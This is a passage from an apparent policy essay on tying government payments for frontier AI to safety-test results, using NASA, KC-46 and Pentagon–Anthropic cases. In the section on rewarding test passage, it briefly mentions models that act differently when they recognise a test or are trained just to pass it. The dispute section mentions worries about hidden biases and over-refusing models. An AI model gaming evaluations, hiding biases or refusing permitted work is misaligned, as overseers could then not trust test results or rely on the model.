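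Passing the test could be worth more than the government's payment if other buyers asked for the same test. Tillipman gives the example of Section 508, a US law that requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products complied, and other public bodies and companies began to ask for the same documents. Many suppliers found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to keep a separate version for the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* likewise claims that federal purchasing shapes the AI industry's standards.

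Requirements can also reach companies that have no government contract. A contractor that builds a federal service on another company's model may have to impose the government's terms on that model's developer. If private customers worth $300 million in profit also required the same passing result, P in the example would rise to $500 million and the month would be worth $78 million.

Section 508 is an encouraging precedent, but accessibility is easier to specify than the safety of a frontier model. The current US process also gives developers no pass to show customers. A "covered" model is one that the government considers capable enough to need special handling, so the label is a warning about risk. Taking part in the process may still impress buyers, as Tillipman expects, but a developer can do so without making its model any safer.

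The last argument concerns competition. A developer that spends a month on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. If all bidders have to pass the same test, the rival needs that month too, and D falls for every bidder.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled how much this kind of rivalry discourages delay. In the model, three developers compete for commercial leadership while AI is taking over AI research, and faster progress raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. In the main case, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure that adds up the risk over time, by at least 0.083. Without the race for leadership, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough. Rivalry therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk reduction a developer requires before it will delay.

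Gan also found that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The size of these effects depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that developers would choose to put half their computing power into making models more capable, which required strong rivalry.

The same model also shows a weakness in the argument for a common test. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes safety audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the audits can reduce risk by getting developers to put more effort into safety, but they don't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by going faster. Similarly, if each bidder could take a common safety test whenever it was ready, the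 first to pass would still reach the market first. Requiring the same minimum testing period for every bidder would reduce the advantage of hurrying more, although developers that didn't bid could ignore it.

### The conditions for the argument to work

Withholding payment will delay an unsafe release only if the payment is large compared with what the developer would lose by waiting. Government contracts may be small beside a frontier developer's other revenue, though supporters can argue that effects on its reputation and on sales to other customers might add to the incentive. A buyer could also reduce the loss from waiting, as NASA did in COTS by not ending agreements over lateness alone.

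The test has to detect the dangers that matter, since the developer is paid only for raising p, its chance of passing. Delaney, who supports prizes for hardware, doubts that anyone could specify a solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) in enough detail for a technical prize. One alternative is a very large prize that a varied panel of safety researchers would award by their own judgement. Preparing narrowly for such a panel would be harder than for a published test, but so would predicting whether the prize would be paid. The developer would then be unsure how much another month's work would raise p, which would weaken the incentive.

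The buyer also has to be willing to refuse payment. In October 2007, NASA ended its $207 million agreement with Rocketplane Kistler because the company had not raised the private money it had promised. NASA had kept the early milestone payments small for this reason and had paid only $32 million. Within four months it gave the remaining $170 million to another company, Orbital Sciences. Rocketplane Kistler missed a financial milestone, so the case does not show how NASA would have treated a failed safety test.

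NASA could act quickly because it then regarded commercial cargo as a secondary effort. By 2011 it was relying on its cargo suppliers, and its final report describes them as "too important to fail". It was similarly dependent on Boeing when it later made concessions to the company. An agency buying AI could copy the early COTS arrangement by keeping the first payments small and having a second developer ready to take over.

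Finally, release has to wait for the test. This can make the incentive stronger than the basic formula suggests. Suppose a model that fails needs three more months of work before its developer may release it. The developer then loses three months as well as the payment. With the original figures, an extra month of testing beforehand is worthwhile if delay costs less than $60 million a month, compared with $33 million when failure forfeits only the payment.

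If the developer can release its model before passing the government's test, it can sell the model first and prepare for the test afterwards. Waiting to take the test then delays only the government's payment, so D is small and the formula predicts a lot of testing, but that testing would happen after the public already had the model. To prevent this, an agency would need a clause barring the developer from releasing the model to anyone until it had passed. A developer would sign only if the contract was worth more to it than the sales it might lose by waiting.

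## The case that it rewards passing the test instead of being safe

A payment for passing a safety test rewards only the work that helps a model pass. Suppose a contract requires a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but not of whether it deceives users during long tasks. The government pays the developer nothing for work on deception, and that work occupies staff who could be preparing for the pathogen test. The developer could also train the model just to pass that particular test, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Critics therefore fear that withholding payment could improve test results but leave more dangers unaddressed than an ordinary contract would.

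### Work that a contract cannot measure

Employers often pay a flat wage even when they could measure output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) offered an explanation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Higher pay for the measured tasks gives the worker a reason to neglect the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does better with a weak incentive or none. In a standard example, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get higher scores but less creative thinking.

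Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff and divides them between tested and untested dangers in proportion to how much each kind of work is worth to it. If both are worth the same, 50 people work on each. If a government payment makes work on tested dangers three times as valuable, 75 people do that and 25 work on untested dangers. The developer could hire more staff, but at the same ratio it would need 200 in total to have 50 working on untested dangers again.

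The argument assumes that the developer would do some of the unmeasured work anyway. If it would otherwise do none, a payment for passing can only add effort. The argument also assumes that measured and unmeasured work compete for the same people. Some safety research, such as finding a better way to inspect a model's internal workings, helps with both, so paying for results on tested dangers could also reduce untested ones.

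*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that a private supplier paid an agreed price keeps whatever it saves, so it ignores harm to quality that the contract cannot specify and cuts costs too far. A government employee doing the same job gains less from a saving and so has less reason to make it. The paper applies this model to private prisons, where a company can save money by hiring cheaper guards and no contract can fully describe how guards should treat prisoners.

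An AI developer might save $5 million by dropping an open-ended search for unknown dangers. If the government's test does not cover what the search would have found, the developer still gets paid and keeps the $5 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government would get the saving, so the developer would have little reason to drop the search.

However, Hart and colleagues also found that a private supplier has a stronger incentive than a government employee to improve quality. A developer whose AI model caused a disaster would lose customers and might face lawsuits, so it would not ignore the harm completely.

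### Fixed prices for work that will change

A buyer can reduce these gaps by writing a more detailed contract, which is easier for a car park than for a spacecraft. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled this choice using facts from the construction industry. When a project is simple, the buyer can afford a nearly complete design, and a fixed price gives the supplier a reason to control its costs. A complete design for a complex project costs too much, so the plan will have to change during the work. Under a fixed price, the two sides must renegotiate each change, whereas under cost-plus terms the buyer can order the change and reimburse the supplier for its cost. In a 1999 version of the paper, Bajari and Tadelis found that cost-plus also has the advantage when finishing quickly is more valuable.

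Changing a contract can be expensive even for routine work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a study of highway paving by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates that adaptation costs account for about 10 per cent of the winning bid on average. The share would probably be higher for frontier AI, where researchers keep discovering new dangers to test for. An agency that expects to negotiate over every new test may also order fewer of them.

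NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reasoned in much the same way before the agency signed its crew contracts. Its chairman, the retired vice admiral Joseph Dyer, told Congress that fixed prices suit low-risk work whose requirements both sides clearly understand. Dyer (2012) argued in *Statement of VADM Joseph W. Dyer* that certifying a new crew spacecraft met neither condition, and that cost-plus terms would benefit both safety and schedule.

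At the time, companies were designing their spacecraft under development agreements that barred NASA from telling them what it would eventually require for certification. One contractor told the panel that it looked for clues in NASA officials' body language, including "winks and nods". A developer preparing for a vaguely defined AI safety test could also end up looking for hints from the examiners, and would learn more about them than about its model.

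### When waiting costs more than failing

In the earlier formula, D was the whole cost of a month's delay. The contract causes part of that cost, because a supplier that isn't paid until it passes the test still has to pay its staff.

Let R be the monthly cost of the team, D the other costs of a month's delay, F the cost of a failed attempt and k the number of months before the developer can try again. Suppose it is sure to pass the second time. It then collects the full payment whether it passes now or later, so the payment drops out of the comparison. The developer should test for another month before its first attempt when:

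rise in p × (F + k × (D + R)) > D + R

The running cost R makes failure more expensive, because the developer has to keep paying its team until the second attempt. But it also makes waiting more expensive, and the developer is certain to pay for the extra month, whereas it might have passed the test without it.

Suppose the developer's team costs $8 million a month, delay costs another $2 million a month, a failed attempt costs $20 million, and the developer can try again after three months. As in the earlier example, an extra month of testing raises the chance of passing on the first attempt from 0.70 to 0.85. The table compares a contract that pays only if the developer passes with one that reimburses the team's cost every month.

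| | Payment only on passing | Team costs repaid monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another month of testing | $10 million | $2 million |
| Cost of failing the first attempt | $50 million | $26 million |
| Value of the better chance of passing | $7.5 million | $3.9 million |
| What the developer does | Attempts the test now | Tests for another month |

Withholding payment nearly doubles the cost of failure in this example, yet the developer takes the test earlier and with less preparation. This result depends on how soon it can try again. If a second attempt took a year to arrange, failing would cost the developer $140 million under payment on passing, and the extra month of preparation would be worth $21 million, so it would wait. Repeating a spaceflight can take years, but an AI developer might be able to retest a model within weeks. The same payment term could therefore lead an AI company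 to rush even if it made a spacecraft company cautious.

A buyer could avoid this by paying for time spent testing. Suppose the government covered the team's $8 million monthly cost for documented testing before the first attempt, but paid nothing toward it after a failure. Another month would then cost the developer only $2 million, while failing would still cost $50 million. With the same chances of passing as before, the developer would test for two extra months, compared with one if the government also covered the team's costs after a failure. The government would need to cap the number of months it covered and check that the developer was testing.

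Paying all of a supplier's costs gives the supplier less reason to finish. The Space Review's *Reassessing NASA procurement strategy* reports that NASA's SLS Moon rocket, bought on cost-plus terms, suffered the same bloat and overruns as the programme before it, and recommends mixing contract types.

Cost-plus contracts did not guarantee safety either. NASA used them to develop the space shuttle, and at least one analysis from the time of the first launch put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 1,000 or lower. Dyer told Congress that NASA had since recalculated the risk of that flight as 1 in 12.

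### Why staff might keep quiet about a fault

An engineer who finds a fault shortly before a test usually has some discretion in rating how serious it is. If a serious rating would stop a payment, the engineer's managers have a reason to prefer a milder one. They can also avoid the question by not running the experiment that would settle it. Either way, the government learns less about the model than it would if payment did not depend on the answer.

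Suppose that reporting a fault would cost a developer $15 million, and that the government has a one-in-five chance of finding it without help. The developer gains by keeping quiet unless discovery would cost it more than $75 million. The False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, generally makes a supplier that knowingly deceives the government pay three times the loss. That would be $45 million here, which is too little to make reporting the better choice. Deception would also be difficult to prove if the developer had recorded the fault and called it minor.

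A contract could instead pay developers to disclose faults. With the same figures, a reward of a little over $6 million for reporting the fault would make honesty cheaper, because keeping quiet would cost the developer $9 million on average. However, developers might then report trivial faults, or leave real ones unrepaired until they had collected the reward. The government would need to limit the reward to serious faults and have someone with no stake in the payment decide which ones qualify.

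That person should probably not work for the agency buying the model, because buyers also have reasons to play down faults. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that Isaacman blamed NASA's failure to declare Starliner's 2024 flight a mishap at the time on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on schedule. Declaring a mishap would not have automatically reduced Boeing's payment, so the payment terms do not explain the decision. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the safety panel as writing that the failure to declare one had "weakened the institutional learning process".

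### What the safety panel concluded later

NASA chose fixed prices for the crew contracts despite the panel's advice. In its 2013 report, the panel warned that "force-fitting" the programme into a fixed-price contract with only the money available could harm safety. Congress had just given the programme $696 million of the $821 million NASA had requested for 2014. According to SpaceNews, the panel also warned that bidders could take NASA's request for proposals as a sign that cost mattered more than safety.

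In its 2025 report, published in February 2026, the panel concluded that the crew contracts' structure had directly influenced how the companies staffed their engineering teams, verified their work and shared information (summarised in Military Aerospace, *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, 2026). NASA had applied terms meant for buying a commercial service to spacecraft still in development, and the panel thought this had affected how much risk the companies accepted.

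The panel had warned a year earlier that contractors whose interests differed from NASA's could end up making decisions about risk, according to The Spokesman-Review. Panel member Katrina McFarland said in December 2025 that relying too heavily on contractors' assurances had weakened "safety accountability, schedule stability and engineering rigor" (SpaceNews' *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*). NASA's investigators also listed the agency's hands-off contract approach among the root causes of Starliner's problems (Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026).

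These criticisms are mainly that NASA's engineers saw too little of the companies' work, which could happen under a fixed price even if the buyer never withheld a payment. They include no example of a milestone that led a company to hurry or hide a fault. The panel had also opposed fixed prices for certification since 2012, so its later findings are not fully independent support for that view. The panel formally recommended that NASA match its contracts to the oversight it needs, and according to NASA, Isaacman promised to review when the agency should build, buy or pay for a service.

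A panel member named McErlean had earlier reported the opposite effect, saying that the crew contracts' limit on the risk of losing the crew had led both companies to make their systems "considerably safer than they might have been" (quoted in *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*). A measured target can therefore lead companies to do real safety work, at least on the dangers included in the calculation. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry group, adds that more than 75 people have flown on commercial rockets and that NASA's commercial cargo and crew programmes have saved the government billions of dollars.

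### The Air Force's KC-46 tanker

The US Air Force has tried withholding payment on a much larger purchase. In 2011, Boeing won a fixed-price incentive contract to develop the KC-46, an aircraft that refuels others in flight. The contract set a ceiling of $4.9 billion for the first four aircraft and gave the Air Force options to buy 175 more at prices or price limits agreed in advance. Boeing had to correct any failure to meet the specifications at its own expense. By February 2019, Boeing expected development to cost $1.3 billion more than the ceiling, according to *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

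The Air Force accepted the first tanker in January 2019, about three years late, with three faults that it had classed as critical:

- The KC-46's crew guide the refuelling boom by camera instead of looking through a window. In some light they could not see the other aircraft well enough.
- They could therefore hit that aircraft without noticing, which might damage the coating that hides a stealth aircraft from radar.
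- The boom was too stiff for lighter aircraft, which had to push hard against it and could lunge forward when it disconnected. On the A-10 attack aircraft, the boom might then strike the windshield.

Air Force officials told GAO that they wanted the extra capability and needed aircraft for further testing. They restricted some refuelling and withheld 20 per cent of each tanker's price, up to $28 million. By July 2019 the Air Force had withheld $360 million on 13 aircraft (Government Executive, *The U.S. Air Force Has Withheld $360M*, 2019). The total could have reached $1.5 billion if it had withheld the maximum on all 52 aircraft then on order (Air Force Times, *Boeing delivers first KC-46, but fixes to technical problems still years away*, 2019).

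In April 2020, before Boeing had repaired the faults, the Air Force released $882 million it had withheld on 33 tankers. The Air Force Reserve Command announced that the release was meant to help Boeing's cash flow during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials then hoped to have a new camera system in 2023. They now expect it in early 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force expects new KC-46 vision system in 2028* (2026), nearly eight years after Boeing got the money. The Air Force has attributed some of the delay to aviation certification, so it is hard to know how much sooner the system would have arrived if the Air Force had kept the money.

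The stiff boom shows that the government can end up paying to fix a danger the specification left out. The contract did not state how much force it should take to compress the boom, and the Air Force had agreed to the figure Boeing proposed. Boeing therefore had no contractual duty to fix the boom for free, whereas it had to redesign the cameras at its own expense. GAO put the government's cost for redesigning and refitting the boom at more than $300 million. It did not suggest that Boeing had made the boom stiff to save money.

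Boeing also prioritized the work that brought in money, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Once the Air Force had ordered production aircraft, Boeing concentrated on building them and on the tests required before delivery. Air Force officials would have preferred more work on certifying the aircraft that would receive the fuel, so that they could begin their own operational tests. Boeing became eligible for further payment when the Air Force accepted a tanker. The operational tests came later, and the government paid for them.

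However, the KC-46 contract tied less money to testing than NASA's did. The Air Force made regular payments based on what Boeing had spent. By November 2015 it had made 80 per cent of the payments allowed for the four development aircraft, although Boeing had completed only 15 per cent of the flight tests. In 2016 it ordered the first production aircraft with about a third of the flight tests done, instead of the 66 per cent originally planned. Some of the tanker's problems therefore came from paying too early, which is what supporters of milestone payments want to prevent.

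Refusing to accept aircraft worked better on a simpler fault. In February 2019 the Air Force stopped taking deliveries of tankers after finding tools and other debris inside them. Boeing could correct this quickly and cheaply. It introduced daily inspections, and in March its own inspectors found more debris, even though the discovery stopped deliveries again until Boeing made further changes.

By 2026 Boeing had lost more than $7 billion on the KC-46, including a $565 million charge that January. The $882 million the Air Force temporarily withheld was about an eighth of the total loss, so most of the financial pressure on Boeing came from the fixed price. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has called the agreement a "bad contract for the last decade" and wants to make money on the next one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Vice Chief*. He was complaining about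 profit and did not say the contract had made the tanker unsafe.

Boeing has spent more on certification under a fixed price when it had to. In July 2026 it took a $280 million loss on the new Air Force One, partly to pay for more certification work, bringing its total losses on the aircraft to more than $3 billion. Those losses also reflect Boeing's pricing, since it bid aggressively low for several fixed-price contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Boeing's Air Force One replacement racks up $280M charge*.

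The Air Force is now using future orders to pressure Boeing. It wants 75 more tankers but will not commit money to them until Boeing has a definite plan for fixing five critical faults, according to Defense Daily's *Mitigation Or Fix Of Five Cat 1 KC-46A Deficiencies Needed*. At the projected 2028 price of about $334 million each, up from $235 million the year before, the order would cost about $25 billion, far more than the Air Force ever withheld. But the Air Force has already decided to buy the tankers without a competition, so Boeing has little reason to fear losing the order to a rival.

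## The case that governments buy too little to change a release date

Air forces are almost the only buyers of refuelling tankers, so Boeing has to take notice when the US Air Force withholds payment. An AI developer sells much the same model to companies and consumers around the world, and it can keep earning from them while a government disputes a test. Some critics therefore see government purchasing as a weak way to influence developers. They would rely instead on laws that bind every developer, licences required to release a model, or liability for the harm a model does.

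Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls "regulation by contract" flexible but "profoundly inadequate". A contract binds only its signatories, who can rewrite it without public debate. A supplier that objects to how the government uses its model may wait months or years for a ruling. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle such questions. The argument concerns military surveillance and weapons, and accountability more than money. It also applies to release dates, because a developer without a government contract can ignore the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes much the same about purchasing rules.

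When the Pentagon cancelled an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in February, Fortune (2026) judged that this was not a huge blow to a company reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year.

### What the US government pays for frontier AI

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced a ceiling of $200 million for each. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). By the end of March 2026, it had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised the agreement's recorded potential value by one dollar, but HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, still showed only $2.0 million committed.

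HigherGov also lists an initial $2 million for Anthropic's agreement, and it lists $2 million as the most Google's agreement is worth. A fourth agreement with the next number in the series, presumably xAI's, also began with $2 million, according to HigherGov. The Pentagon therefore committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million. The entries for Anthropic and the fourth company date from August 2025, so they would not show later payments. None of the entries would show what the Pentagon's other contractors pay for models. Palantir, for example, supplies Claude to the military as part of its Maven targeting system.

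A wider count gives larger sums. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, a little under $3 billion a year, and could eventually spend $91.8 billion, almost 99 per cent of it on defence. Frontier developers receive only part of this money, because the count includes any kind of AI and large established contractors hold much of the value. Even the full $3 billion a year would be only about 0.1 per cent of world spending on AI in 2026, which one forecast puts at $2.52 trillion.

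Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, began offering ChatGPT at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). It added xAI's Grok at $0.42 the next month (GSA, 2025). FedScoop reported that GSA aimed to remove the barrier to trying such tools.

Usage fees are now replacing the cheapest offers. Since October 2026, agencies have been able to buy ChatGPT at half the normal price per token, the unit of text developers charge for. GSA says the deal has no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. By late November, Claude was available at a 40 per cent discount, according to GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI). Gemini still cost $0.47 per agency and Grok $0.42.

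A $1 licence leaves the government almost nothing to withhold. Denford and colleagues count 441 federal agencies. If all of them bought ChatGPT at $1, OpenAI would stand to lose $441 by failing a test. GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion, which gives some idea of how much access the developers gave away, but the government cannot use a milestone contract to withhold money it never agreed to pay. Developers presumably accept such prices because they hope to win paying users later, so exclusion could still cost them future sales.

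An agency that pays usage fees can stop paying and switch to another model the same day a test goes badly. But without a spending commitment, the developer cannot know how much a failure would cost it. An agency that wanted the test to affect the developer's plans would have to promise a minimum amount of business to a model that passed.

### What the purchasing rules ask for

Federal agencies mostly buy AI as commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The Pentagon's four agreements, however, are "other transactions", which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The parties can negotiate almost any terms, including payment for passing a safety test, but the regulation's standard clauses apply only if the parties include them.

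The rules agencies have added for AI mainly concern buying it quickly and using it freely. In its guidance, GSA advises agencies to try a tool with a small group first and requires cloud suppliers to have a federal security authorisation or be obtaining one. The guidance does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts within 180 days. In his memo, which Tillipman quotes, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GSA has proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies, under which a model could not refuse a request because of its developer's own policies.

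Agencies also have little organised experience to draw on when they write AI contracts. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon, GSA and two other departments systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed.

### How much would pay for a month's wait

Anthropic's expected revenue of $18 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion a month, gives a rough figure for the cost of a month's delay in the earlier formula. The revenue estimate dates from February, so it may well be too low now.

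Delaying a new model by a month would cost Anthropic much less than $1.5 billion, because it would go on selling its existing models. It might lose some customers to a rival and postpone other sales. Outsiders do not know how large the loss would be, so the table shows results for several possible losses, each a share of a month's revenue. As before, the delay raises the chance of passing by 15 percentage points, and a failed attempt costs $20 million on top of the lost payment.

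| Share of a month's revenue lost | Cost of the delay | Payment needed to make waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 million | $80 million |
| 5% | $75 million | $480 million |
| 10% | $150 million | $980 million |
| 25% | $375 million | $2.48 billion |

If Anthropic stood to lose a full $200 million payment, the extra month would be worth $33 million to it, which is 2.2 per cent of a month's revenue, or about 16 hours' worth. The $2 million that the Pentagon actually committed would add $300,000 to the value of the month, which Anthropic would earn in about nine minutes. A developer with twice the revenue would earn these sums in half the time.

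These comparisons use revenue because the developers' profits on each model are not public. Only the profit from the payment, after the cost of serving the government, should count, so the real incentive would be less than $33 million.

A fine can be much larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $18 billion in turnover, the maximum is $540 million. If another month of testing cut the chance of that fine by 15 percentage points, it would reduce the company's expected fine by $81 million.

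That is 5.4 per cent of a month's revenue, and the percentage stays the same however large the company grows, while a fixed $200 million contract matters less as revenue rises. Google's turnover also includes advertising, so its maximum fine could be very large compared with what it earns from AI. A developer faces the fine whether or not it sells anything to a European government.

Even so, $81 million would not make a month's delay worthwhile for a developer that would lose 10 per cent of a month's revenue by waiting. The Commission would also have to find a breach of the law, and it could impose less than the maximum. Its power to restrict a model's access to the European market may be the greater threat. A company with annual revenue of $18 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, would lose $300 million for each month it was shut out of that market. A licensing law would go further and put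 all sales of an unapproved model at risk.

### Why the public release can go ahead anyway

A government that pays only for models that pass its tests controls only its own purchases. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model before the military uses it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. A bad result could keep the model off military networks, but Anthropic's other customers do not have to wait for the results.

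The clause against early release described earlier would need to identify the model and define release, so that the developer could not offer a "preview" to millions of people during the test. It would also need a deadline for the government's decision, because few developers would let a slow agency keep a finished product off the market indefinitely. The developer itself would have to sign, because a reseller cannot promise that the developer will delay a release. In its list, GSA directs agencies to resellers for Claude, Gemini and Grok.

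Breaking the promise would have to cost more than the contract price, or the developer could release the model early and give up the payment. The contract could set a larger sum as damages, or let the government ask a court to stop the release.

A developer might refuse such a clause. Suppose each month of delay costs it $150 million, and it has a 30 per cent chance of failing the first test, which would delay release by three months. The expected cost of delay is then $135 million. If failing also forfeited a $200 million payment for good and cost another $20 million, the contract would bring in $134 million on average before counting the delay. Signing would therefore leave the developer about $1 million worse off, even if the whole payment were profit.

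If the developer could still collect the payment after a successful retest, signing would be worth about $59 million to it. The clause would then keep a failed model off the market for three months. But another month of testing beforehand would cost the developer $150 million and be worth only about $70 million to it, so it would still take the test as early as it could.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

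A government may also use its purchases to ask for fewer safeguards. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

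On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

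The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and military commanders decide how to fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials call the company for permission to exceed one of its limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

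Anthropic says Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not foresee what AI can do. It also says it has never objected to a particular military operation, and that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The courts have disagreed. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, although the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under another law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government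 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

The disagreement is partly about testing. A developer that cannot reach an installed model could still build unwanted limits into the next one. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon can test each new model before using it, and that its records contained no explanation of why those tests would miss hidden biases. If the Pentagon is right to doubt its tests, tying payment to similar tests would give it little assurance about safety either.

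The two sides also disagree about which failure is more dangerous. Anthropic worries that Claude will make a lethal mistake, whereas the appeals court's majority described "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). If a buyer with that priority wrote the milestone, a developer might have to weaken its safeguards to get paid.

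The Pentagon depended on Claude even as it was trying to get rid of it. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on the model so heavily that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. NASA was similarly reluctant to lose Boeing, but the Pentagon had more suppliers to turn to. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil in August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

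Having several suppliers would help an agency enforce a safety test, but it also helps an agency that wants fewer restrictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

Anthropic did not give in when it lost the contract. The larger threat was to its other business, and it told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars. But Hegseth's order to contractors went far beyond refusing a payment. Lin blocked the order, finding that the law it relied on gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. An agency that only withheld a milestone payment would affect a developer's other customers much less.

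### When purchasing might matter more

Supporters of purchasing reply that the contract price understates a government's influence. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its requirements can spread beyond military systems. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that purchasing can shape the design of military AI before anyone uses it. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement a "core governance tool", although it puts the median state AI contract at only about $1 million.

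Approval would matter as much as the table requires only if other buyers followed the government's lead. If a month's delay costs a developer $150 million and the government offers $200 million, private sales that depended on passing the same test would have to add another $780 million in profit. Private customers might not follow. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal, a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. OpenAI soon announced tighter wording on domestic surveillance, which Tillipman attributes to the public backlash rather than any formal review.

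A smaller developer would have more reason to wait. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year and a month's delay costs it a tenth of a month's revenue, or about $4 million. A $200 million payment would make that month worth $33 million to the company, so it would test for longer. Government purchasing might therefore work well on specialist suppliers of military AI, and on contractors that build government systems from other companies' models. Such a contractor could refuse to use a model that had not passed the tests, though the model's developer might still earn most of its money elsewhere.

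Governments could also combine their purchases. The vaccine commitment described earlier raised $1.5 billion in this way. A similar sum for a frontier model would make another month of testing worth about $228 million, enough to outweigh a delay that cost $150 million. GSA's discounts for ChatGPT and Claude already extend to state, local and tribal governments, so some of the arrangements for joint buying exist. Several countries would find it harder to agree on a test, particularly if one wanted a model that rarely refused requests and another wanted stronger safeguards. They would also have to commit the money in advance, which the current usage deals do not require.

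### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Developers sometimes delay a model for reasons unrelated to a customer's payment terms. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

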